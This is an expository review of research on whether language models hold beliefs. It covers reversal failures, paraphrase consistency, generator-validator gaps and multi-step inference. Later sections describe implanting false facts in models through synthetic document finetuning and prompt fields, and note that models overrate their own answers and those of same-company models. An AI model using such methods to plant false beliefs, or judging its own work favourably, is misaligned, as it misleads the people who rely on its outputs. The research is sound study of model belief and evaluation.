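Suppose a model's training text says only that Omar is the father of Ben. The model might fail to answer who Ben's father is because it doesn't understand how the relation works, for example that if Ben is Omar's son, Omar is Ben's father. Or it might understand this but be unable to start from Ben's name. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on artificial text about invented families.

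| Question | Relation word | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Omar is the father of who? | the same | the same |
| Who is the son of Omar? | changed | the same |
| Who is the father of Ben? | the same | reversed |

The question about Omar's son requires the model to know how "son" relates to "father", but it still goes from Omar to Ben. With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse when the names were reversed, even though the question used the relation word they had learned. This also happened with symmetric relations like "friend". The gap almost vanished when the training text gave people's jobs in both orders.

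This is good evidence that word order causes the failures, at least in small models that learn from simple, repetitive sentences. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the two orders in a model trained on ordinary text, but a tester can still use their method. If a model can name the county whose administrative centre is Vadsø, it should also be able to name the county that Vadsø administers. The second question changes the relation but still goes from Vadsø to Finnmark.

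### One stored fact or two

Developers can train a model to answer correctly in both directions, but it may not learn the two directions as a single fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training that hides some of the words in a sentence and makes the model fill them in. It tested BERT-Large, an older model that reads the text on both sides of a gap, and Gemma 3 4B, which works from left to right like most chatbots. Most of the training facts appeared in both orders, but the tested facts appeared in only one.

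| Facts | BERT-Large, hidden words | Gemma 3 4B, hidden words | Either model, first-named thing never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |

The figures show how often each model answered the reverse question correctly. Accuracy was near zero after ordinary training. It was also near zero after training with hidden words if the model never had to fill in the thing named first in the sentence, which is the answer to a reverse question.

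Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they answered a question and its reverse. If both answers came from one representation of the fact, the two sets of activations should be similar, or the same kind of shift should lead from one to the other for every fact. But the two sets were far apart, and a probe couldn't distinguish the shift between them from a shift to some other fact. That other fact could be completely unrelated in Gemma, but was usually about the same thing in BERT. They conclude that the models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries.

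The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The probe could detect only simple, linear patterns, as the paper acknowledges. Activations were also measured when the model was about to produce two different names, so both answers might still draw on a single entry in the weights.

There is also evidence that a model can learn to answer reverse questions without being trained on the reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text of a model with a billion weights. These statements don't mention whom Alice married, yet the model's score on reverse questions rose from near zero to 50%. The result fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model needs practice at producing the first name, but here the practice didn't have to involve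 the second name. However, one of the statements Ma and colleagues suggest, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to stating the reverse fact.

Whether separate entries for the same fact matter depends on the standard for belief. They would rule out tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires one internal state behind all the answers. They make no difference to Schwitzgebel's belief\* as long as the model gives the right answers. They still matter to users in practice, because correcting one entry may leave the other unchanged.

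### The same question in other words

Rewording a question should be an easier test than reversing it, and a failure is harder to excuse because even on Hoek's account a reworded question is the same question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including several Llama and Qwen models and GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test. They had another model reword the questions, removed any versions that seemed to change the meaning, and had each tested model give its most likely answer so that random sampling couldn't cause a difference.

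On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 37.4% on average over all the wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied across the wordings. For 13.9%, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade over all the wordings. Overall accuracy hardly changed because rewording turned about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong.

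Calderon and colleagues compared each model's success on questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with its success on more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. They judged each question by eight replies, which gives a steadier result than one. But this kind of test can miss changes that cancel out, so wording could still have affected individual answers.

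The grades don't distinguish between kinds of inconsistency that matter for belief. A model that answers "Vadsø" to one wording and "I'm not sure" to another may have a belief that it can't always recall. Answering "Vadsø" and then "Kirkenes" is worse, because the second answer contradicts the first. Two different wrong answers, such as "Kirkenes" and "Alta", would get the same grade and so count as consistent. Some of the new wordings may also have changed the question slightly, since human checkers agreed that the meaning was the same for 92–98% of the pairs they saw, depending on the question set.

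Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model which answers at least one wording correctly has the knowledge but can't reliably retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about models that get the original right and a paraphrase wrong. But a lucky guess could also produce a right answer, as it could in GPT-4's ten tries. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword questions for itself before answering, it mostly stopped declining to answer. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned first, though neither change eliminated the inconsistency.

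### What people can do, and what training can hide

People also find one direction easier. In *Spacing, Feedback, and Testing Boost Vocabulary Learning in a Web Application*, learners recalled 72% of words going from the foreign language to their own, and 54% the other way. That gap is twice GPT-5's, and we wouldn't conclude from it that the learners don't believe what the words mean. It may be partly because unfamiliar words are hard to produce. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) reports that people recall pairs of familiar words about equally well in both directions, but do better going forwards through groups of three and longer lists.

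So a gap of a few points isn't a good reason to deny that a model believes something, but a score near zero is a better one. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people to match items in one direction and found robust evidence that they had also learned the reverse. GPT-3 showed no sign of this with the invented celebrities. Having separate entries for the two directions may not distinguish models from people, however. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that, for pairs of words with related meanings, people's forward and backward associations can change independently.

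Passing can mislead as well, because a model whose training text gave a fact in both orders may have learned two separate answers, each tied to its own question. Testers who can retrain the model can avoid this by teaching it a new fact in one order and asking for it in the other. They can also change a fact the model already has and see whether the reverse answer changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Kevin Meng and others in which the reverse answer stayed the same. Someone with access only to a chatbot can't run either test, and has to rely on facts that people rarely write in the reverse order, such as the names of celebrities' parents.

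## Offering the model right and wrong answers to judge

Luxembourg borders Belgium, France and Germany. Suppose that two models, C and D, both name exactly these three whenever a tester asks which countries border Luxembourg. The tester then asks about five countries one at a time, fifty times each and in a new conversation each time. The table shows how often each model agreed that the country borders Luxembourg. (The numbers are invented.)

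| Country | Borders Luxembourg | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | yes | 50 | 49 |
| France | yes | 49 | 50 |
| Germany | yes | 50 | 50 |
| Netherlands | no | 2 | 41 |
| Switzerland | no | 0 | 3 |

The models give the same answers to the open question, but Model D usually also says "yes" when offered the Netherlands. If that "yes" expresses a belief, Model D is like Rupert, who was right about one newspaper shop and wrong about another. If George's verdict on Rupert applies here, Model C knows which countries border Luxembourg and Model D doesn't, even though both know that Belgium, France and Germany do.

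This counts against Model D's knowledge-wh but not against its having beliefs. Someone who thinks that Luxembourg borders Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands has three true beliefs and one false one. An extra answer is stronger evidence against belief when the question has only one right answer. A model that accepts both Vadsø and Kirkenes as *the* administrative centre of Finnmark contradicts itself, as Model B did with Oslo and Bergen.

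### Running the test

The tester takes four steps.

1. Ask the open question many times and write down every answer the model gives.
2. Add any right answers that are missing and some plausible wrong ones.
3. Ask about each answer separately, in a new conversation, whether it is correct.
4. Report how often the model accepts the right answers and how often it accepts the wrong ones, as two separate figures.

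To score the results, the tester can use the rule from the newspaper example, that someone must know enough true answers and believe no false ones. *Knowledge-wh and False Belief Sensitivity* (2023), a paper in formal logic, considers this version for questions where one true answer is enough:

∃x Kφ(x) ∧ ∀x (Bφ(x) → φ(x)).

Here φ(x) means that x is an answer, K means that the person knows this, and B means that the person believes it. "Which countries border Luxembourg?" asks for all the answers, so the first half becomes ∀x (φ(x) → Kφ(x)). A tester can use acceptance in step 3 as evidence of belief. Applied strictly, the rule would fail a model for one false belief in a hundred, but the people in Phillips and George's experiments judged by degrees, which is a reason to report rates as well as a pass or fail.

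No published study appears to apply the linguists' test to language models directly. The nearest, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), trained eight small and medium-sized models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease, and then continued the training with a different cure. When asked what cures the disease, the models now gave only the new answer. But the new text did not state that the old cure was wrong, so the models could still accept both when offered each separately, which the open question alone would not have shown.

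The same study tested commercial models on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues conclude that if two users disagree and one is right, GPT 5.4 will side with both of them in 10% of cases. That figure is the product of the two acceptance rates (0.80 × 0.12), which assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If the model is more likely to accept any score for some games than for others, it will accept both answers more than 10% of the time. A tester should therefore count the cases where the model accepts both.

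The result also depends on which wrong answers the tester offers. Any model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France. When judging which song held a given position in the American charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected other songs from the top ten more reliably than songs that had held that position a week earlier or later. If the right answer is Luxembourg, the Netherlands is a better wrong answer to offer than Japan.

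### Whether a model accepts its own answers

Most research on this subject tests the narrower question of whether a model agrees with its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. This kind of disagreement is called the generator-validator gap, where the generator is the model giving answers and the validator is the same model judging them.

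Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, noticed that a model could get a perfect score by approving everything. For trivia questions, they therefore had the model write a right answer and a misleading one, then pick the right one from the pair in random order. For Bruce Willis's real first name, for example, the pair was "Walter" and "John". GPT-4 agreed with itself 75.8% of the time on average over five tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. Its agreement was 95.3% on trivia questions but only 62% on a puzzle that involved changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. So even in 2023, GPT-4 rarely disagreed with itself on the kind of question a user might ask about Norway.

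Asking Model D to pick from a pair can't reveal its mistake, however. It might choose Belgium over the Netherlands every time and still accept the Netherlands when that is the only answer offered. Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Li and colleagues raised the consistency of an open model, Alpaca-30B, from 60% to over 90% by training it on pairs of its own responses that agreed. Its answers also improved, although the training data didn't label which ones were right.

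*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. In one test, the model gave an example of a concept and later judged whether what it had given was an example. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89. The average was 0.67 when the model had to give something that was not an example, and 0.60 when it had to give a list of examples. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on the non-examples, below chance.

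They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier medical answers. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. A 0.1 higher consistency score went with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it, so the finding comes only from comparing ten models with each other.

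This result is a warning to someone choosing a medical assistant, but it is less surprising to someone asking whether a model has beliefs, because a person with a false belief will also give the wrong answer and then defend it. Agreement between a model's answers and its judgments is evidence that it has a settled view, whether or not the view is true. But a model that approves whatever it reads will also repeat and approve its mistakes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

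### Comparing the whole range of candidates

A model might judge its most probable answer to be right and still be inconsistent about the others. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two scores for every candidate answer. The first is the log-odds that the model would give the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. The second is the log-odds that it would output "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the answer is right. If the two scores rise and fall together, their correlation is close to 1.

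For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the correlation on questions about what kind of thing something is was 0.76. Part of this correlation arises because both scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among the right answers alone it was 0.55, and among the wrong ones 0.45. On trivia questions, where all the candidates were right, the correlation was only 0.19. In one case, the model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

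The researchers then trained models to rank their judgments in the same order as their answers, which raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. On the trivia questions, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose to 0.57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and right answers dropped far down its list of likely answers. Closer agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't show that a model knows more.

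Perfect agreement may also be the wrong thing to expect. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, ask how the answers and judgments of a rational believer would be related. They represent what the believer thinks about a question as the set of answers it holds valid. For "What's an example of a noble gas?", the correct set contains seven elements, from helium to oganesson. A believer who is sure of its set is consistent if it meets two conditions:

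- when judging, it accepts exactly the answers in the set;
- when answering, it gives some probability to every answer in the set and none to any other.

The second condition allows the probabilities to be very unequal. A believer can say "helium" nearly every time and "oganesson" almost never, and still be certain that both are noble gases.

A believer who isn't sure spreads its confidence over several possible sets of answers. Suppose it is 80% confident that Luxembourg's neighbours are Belgium, France and Germany, and 20% confident that the Netherlands is a neighbour too. Then it should accept the Netherlands with probability 0.20. If it names the Netherlands one time in ten when answering from the second set, it will give that answer with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 when asked for a neighbour. So a consistent believer can accept an answer ten times as often as it gives it.

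To relate the two numbers, the paper adds a third, the probability of giving the answer when asked for a *wrong* one. Write V for the probability of accepting an answer, G for the probability of giving it when asked for a right answer, and W for the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. If V is strictly between 0 and 1, then

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r.

The factor r compares how likely the believer is to give this answer in two situations: when it wants a wrong answer and thinks this one is wrong, and when it wants a right answer and thinks this one is right. In the example, suppose the believer picks the Netherlands one time in ten in both situations. Then r is 1 and W is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. G / W is 0.02 / 0.08, or 1 to 4, which matches the odds of acceptance, 0.20 to 0.80. Dividing by W cancels the effect of some words being more common than others.

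Nobody can measure r in a real model, so the paper assumes that it is close to 1. It also grants that a language model may have no coherent set of beliefs behind its answers. When Gemma-2-9b-it had to name members of categories, the correction raised the correlation between its answers and its judgments from 0.32 to 0.48 without any further training. Some of the gap that other studies measure may therefore come from how common a word is, not from a conflict in what the model holds true.

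### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use ranking to define knowledge. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model fully knows the fact if K is 1. K depends on how one scores the answers, and they compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either of giving the answer or of judging it true. The internal score comes from a probe they trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

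The experiments tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the right answer was added if it hadn't come up. On average, K was 40% higher when measured with the internal score than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Among the external scores, those based on the model's judgment of an answer gave a higher K than those based on its probability of producing that answer, for every model and every kind of question.

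One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of giving it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
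| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1 and Gemma counts as fully knowing who makes the bus. Yet it answers "BMW" about three times in four, and when asked to judge, it accepts BMW Group as readily as Volvo Buses, so it would fail the false-answer test badly. Even the probe gives the best answer a score below 0.5. Ranking the right answer first is a weaker result than accepting it and rejecting the others, and it doesn't help a user who is told "BMW".

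For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never gave it in 1,000 tries. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt could bring out such facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a test that falls between answering and judging, in which the model is given only the first token of the right answer and has to produce the rest. As a control, the model is also given the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were about equally likely beforehand. A tester without access to a model's activations could do something similar by giving the model the first letters of a name.

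### Saying yes or no too readily

A model that says yes to everything accepts every right answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge answers to very hard exam questions. When simply asked whether an answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91% of the right ones, but the paper's figures imply that it also accepted about 89% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 accepted 78% of the right answers and about 45% of the wrong ones. Under a stricter procedure with several rounds of checks, Claude rejected most of the wrong answers but accepted only 16% of the right ones.

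The difference between the two rates is more useful than either rate alone, because it will be near zero for a model that says yes or no regardless of the answer. The difference was 2 points for Claude and 33 for o3. It was 68 for GPT 5.4 on the basketball scores, though that was a different task.

Models can lean towards either yes or no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts in a neutral form ("valid" or "void") and in a yes-or-no form ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the yes-or-no form produced between 31% and 203% more answers on the negative side, which Braun interprets as a bias towards the word "no". But when asked whether they *disagreed* that the clause was valid, all five models said yes more often than their neutral answers would predict. The neutral form nearly always put "valid" first,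 so the models may have favoured the first option in that form. Either way, the wording changed the verdicts, so a tester should ask both whether each answer is right and whether it is wrong.

More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the lean towards yes. Davidson and colleagues found that it reduced the lean in Gemini 3 but made OpenAI's models readier to accept both right and wrong statements. Models may also favour their own work. Nie and colleagues found that models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. This is probably less of a danger with a short answer like "Belgium", which gives little sign of which model wrote it, than with a page of argument.

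### Several right answers, and the difficulty of judging

When a question has several right answers, a model's probability is split among them. A model asked to name a neighbour of Luxembourg may answer Belgium only a third of the time and still be certain about all three neighbours. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

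| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence estimated from agreement among its answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Confidence estimated from its judgments of its answers | 79.3% | 75.5% |

When more right answers were available, the model was right more often, but its answers varied more. A tester who took that variation as a sign of doubt would have been wrong. The model's judgments of its answers hardly changed, which is a good reason to use them for questions with several right answers. But they were far too favorable, since the model tended to approve its answers when only about half were right.

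Competition between candidates also affects judgments if the tester lists them all together. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three models that assign probabilities to the options in a list. When several options were right, the highest and lowest probabilities assigned to them differed by 55 to 74 percentage points on average. The probabilities differed even when the right options were five identical copies. Asking about one answer at a time, as in step 3, avoids this competition.

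Judging an answer and giving one are different tasks, and either can be harder. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models could recognise a new fact before they could produce it. When further training on other facts made them forget it, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognise it. A "yes" may therefore show only that the model can recognise the answer, as with the reversed facts that models could pick from a list but not recall. Rejecting a wrong answer is even weaker evidence, because a model can rule out Japan as a neighbour of Luxembourg without knowing any of the actual neighbours.

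Nie and colleagues also take judging to be the easier task, since o3 answered only 20% of their hard questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. The comparison is misleading because only about 13% of the answers in the sample they used to compare judges were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored about 87%. They also found that models that answer better don't always judge better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging answers when simply asked to.

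A model that rejects its own right answer may lack the belief, or it may be a poor judge of answers. To find out which, the tester can have it judge answers about facts that it gets right however the question is worded and whichever part of the fact the question asks for. If it often misjudges those answers too, its judgments about less familiar facts are weak evidence of what it believes.

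## Checking what else the model concludes from its answer

People combine their beliefs to reach new conclusions. Someone who believes that Vadsø is the administrative centre of Finnmark, and that Finnmark is the only Norwegian county on the Russian border, can work out which town administers the county next to Russia, even if she has never thought about it. A model that can only produce "Vadsø" in response to one particular question can't use that answer to reach the same conclusion. A tester can therefore ask the model other questions whose answers depend on its first one.

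1. List some things that follow from the answer together with other facts the model probably has.
2. Check that the model gets each of those facts right when asked about it alone.
3. Ask for each consequence in a new conversation that doesn't mention the original answer.
4. Do this once with the model answering immediately and once with written reasoning, and report both scores.

In the example, the tester asks for the administrative centre of the Norwegian county that borders Russia. The model has to identify the county as Finnmark, which researchers call the bridge, and then recall that Finnmark's administrative centre is Vadsø. A model that relies on association may well answer "Kirkenes", the town people usually mention with that border. But it could also answer "Vadsø" if a sentence in its training text mentioned the town and Russia together, so one right answer doesn't show that the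 model used both steps.

Only questions where the model knows both facts should count. Suppose it gets both facts right for 160 questions and the combined question right for 96 of them. It has failed to combine what it knows in the other 64, or 40%. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* credits Press and colleagues with naming this kind of failure the compositionality gap.

### Two facts and no conclusion

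*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion weights on about the simplest kind of two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said in three more sentences who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year it hadn't stated directly. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Most models did little better than that. The best reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt mostly removed its advantage over guessing. Every model scored at least 99.1% when it only had to repeat a year stated in the prompt.

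These models were given both facts, so their failure isn't evidence about what they believed. They lacked the skill to combine facts without writing anything down. A tester can check for this by putting both facts about Finnmark in the prompt and asking the same question. If the model still can't answer, the test can't show whether it believes that Vadsø is the administrative centre.

A model can also fail partway through. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reviews studies in which models' activations contained the bridge but the later layers often didn't use it. In the example, the model would get as far as Finnmark but not retrieve its administrative centre. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found something similar in small models they trained on artificial text. One design learned to answer two-step questions and then got worse at them with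 further training, although it could still recall both facts.

Larger models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs of things connected by a third that the prompt never named, such as a national park and the capital of the country it is in. After 20 such pairs, the model completed new ones with high accuracy, and its activations suggested that it identified the unnamed connection, such as the country, first. So a small model's failure to combine facts doesn't reliably predict that a larger one will fail.

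### What written reasoning adds

If a model first writes "The Norwegian county that borders Russia is Finnmark", it then only has to answer an ordinary question about Finnmark, which it can already do. A right answer shows that the model has both facts and can combine them when it writes out the intermediate step, but it may not have connected them before writing that step.

This is no reason to deny that the model believes the two facts, since Hoek's Mandy also had to think about Detroit and Michigan together before she raised her estimate. But Mandy keeps the connection, whereas a model normally loses it when the conversation ends. The model also has to start the relevant reasoning. A model that can work out the answer when asked may still plan a trip to the county's offices and send the traveller to Kirkenes, because nothing in the request prompted it to work out which town the offices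 are in.

The score without reasoning is therefore better evidence of connections the model already has, while the score with reasoning shows what it can work out from the facts it has. Neither is conclusive, because a model may have memorised the combined answer or may do some of the reasoning internally before it writes anything.

### Changing the answer

A stronger test is to change one of the model's answers and see which others change. Suppose a researcher alters a model so that it names Alta as the administrative centre of Finnmark. If the model now also names Alta as the administrative centre of the county next to Russia, it was using the first answer to get the second. If it still names Vadsø, it had probably learned the two answers separately. The ordinary test can't distinguish these cases, because the unaltered model gets both answers right.

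Early attempts to check what else a model concludes used knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods find and overwrite the weights that link a subject to an answer, such as France to Paris. In *Methods for measuring, updating, and visualizing factual beliefs in language models* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues treated such facts as beliefs and asked whether updating one also changed the statements that followed from it. In *Evaluating the ripple effects of knowledge editing in language models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that the methods of the time often changed the edited fact but not its consequences.

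These failures are partly due to the edits, because one false sentence doesn't settle what else should be false. If Rome were the capital of France, either Rome would be in France or France's capital would be abroad, and even a perfectly rational believer wouldn't know which to conclude. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. They therefore wrote a description several paragraphs long for each false fact, with background, supporting reasons and some of its implications.

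### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in three ways.

- They told the model the false fact in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts for each fact, and they used the most convincing.
- They broke the description up into short statements and edited the model's weights with a recent method, AlphaEdit.
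- They trained the model on 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another model wrote the documents. This is called synthetic document finetuning.

The researchers measured "belief depth" by testing whether the model used a fact elsewhere, stood by it under scrutiny, and had activations resembling those for true statements. To test whether it used the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these tasks mentioned the baking temperature, but it could affect the answers. For example, hotter ovens wear out sooner, which raises maintenance costs. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or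 the true one, and the researchers excluded replies that did not clearly fit either.

Editing the weights mostly failed, and generating more versions of each edit didn't help. AlphaEdit often taught the model one part of the story without the rest. It edits links between one short phrase and another, so it may be badly suited to a long story, but Cohen and colleagues had found the same problem with simpler facts.

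Training on documents worked much better. The model used most of the false facts in its tasks and estimates, and a false law of gravity even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The model gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The table shows how the result depended on the kind of fact.

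| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The model used and defended it, and a strict probe couldn't tell it from a true fact |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The model used and defended it, and the strict probe missed three out of five |
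| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | The model used it and mostly defended it, but the strict probe caught it |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it less in tasks and often gave it up under scrutiny, and the strict probe caught it |

The events in the first row are the weakest evidence. The true versions, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising, so the model already leaned towards the false versions before training. In general, the probability the original model gave a false fact was a good predictor of whether the training would work (r² was near 0.6 on most measures).

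Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for the model to adopt a false fact, but variety mattered as well. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did after training on varied documents, but much worse on questions about the fact's consequences. This is close to the difference between a tied answer and a belief, because the model had learned to state the fact but was much less able to use it elsewhere.

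A model that had only been told about the cakes in its system prompt also used 450°F in its code and estimates, so passing the test of consequences doesn't show that a model believes something. It might be pretending, as an actor can work out what his character would say about matters the script leaves out. When the researchers told each model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense, the model with the prompt often dropped the false fact, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it. Training a model in conversations where it had to pretend that a fact was true didn't implant the fact either. The model went back to giving the true answer once the instruction to pretend was gone.

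Reasoning for longer made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the false facts, kept to them over about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, changing position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but chose 450°F. But models were sometimes inconsistent. One used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

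The evidence from activations was mixed. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or a prompt. The strict probe in the table, tested on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on other implanted falsehoods and classed most of the new ones as false. Slocum and colleagues point out that this probe may have detected the documents' odd style rather than disbelief, since the documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

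### A belief that comes with the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effect of such training without repeating it for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each with the relevant fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the field and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

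For most kinds of false fact, the model used the fact nearly as often as a model trained only on documents about that fact, both when asked what followed from it and when asked for an estimate that depended on it. It abandoned the fact more easily than the other model when a user pushed back. Training it further not to mention the field raised some of the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this also made the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted almost exactly what the scores measured.

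This is hard to call a belief in the ordinary sense, since the model takes the fact for granted only while the field contains it. The researchers say that by "believes" they mean that the model behaves as if it does. Their results also show why a tester should look for changes that *shouldn't* happen. Changing a belief about cakes should affect related beliefs about ovens, but not beliefs about whether Hogwarts exists. Yet training a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, including some unrelated to the fact.

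### Consequences that are only probable

Many consequences aren't certain. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, someone who learns of a new planet in 2025 should become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. Bayes' rule says how much more. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e),

where P(h) is the credence in h beforehand, P(e | h) is how likely the evidence would be if h were true, and P(e) is the sum of P(h) × P(e | h) over all the hypotheses.

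Suppose a model gives a patient's illness four possible causes, says how likely a certain test result would be for each of them, and then sees that result. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cause | Credence before | Chance of the result | Credence by Bayes' rule | Credence the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
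| D | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The model moves in the right direction but not far enough. All the numbers are its own, so the last two columns should agree even if it is wrong about medicine. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure this kind of disagreement and call it the information processing gap. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe the method as using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's final credences over four hypotheses with the product of its own earlier figures. One form of this measure is the sum of q × ln(q / b) over the hypotheses, where q is the model's credence in a hypothesis and b is the credence Bayes' rule gives. It is zero when the two columns match and about 0.03 in the example.

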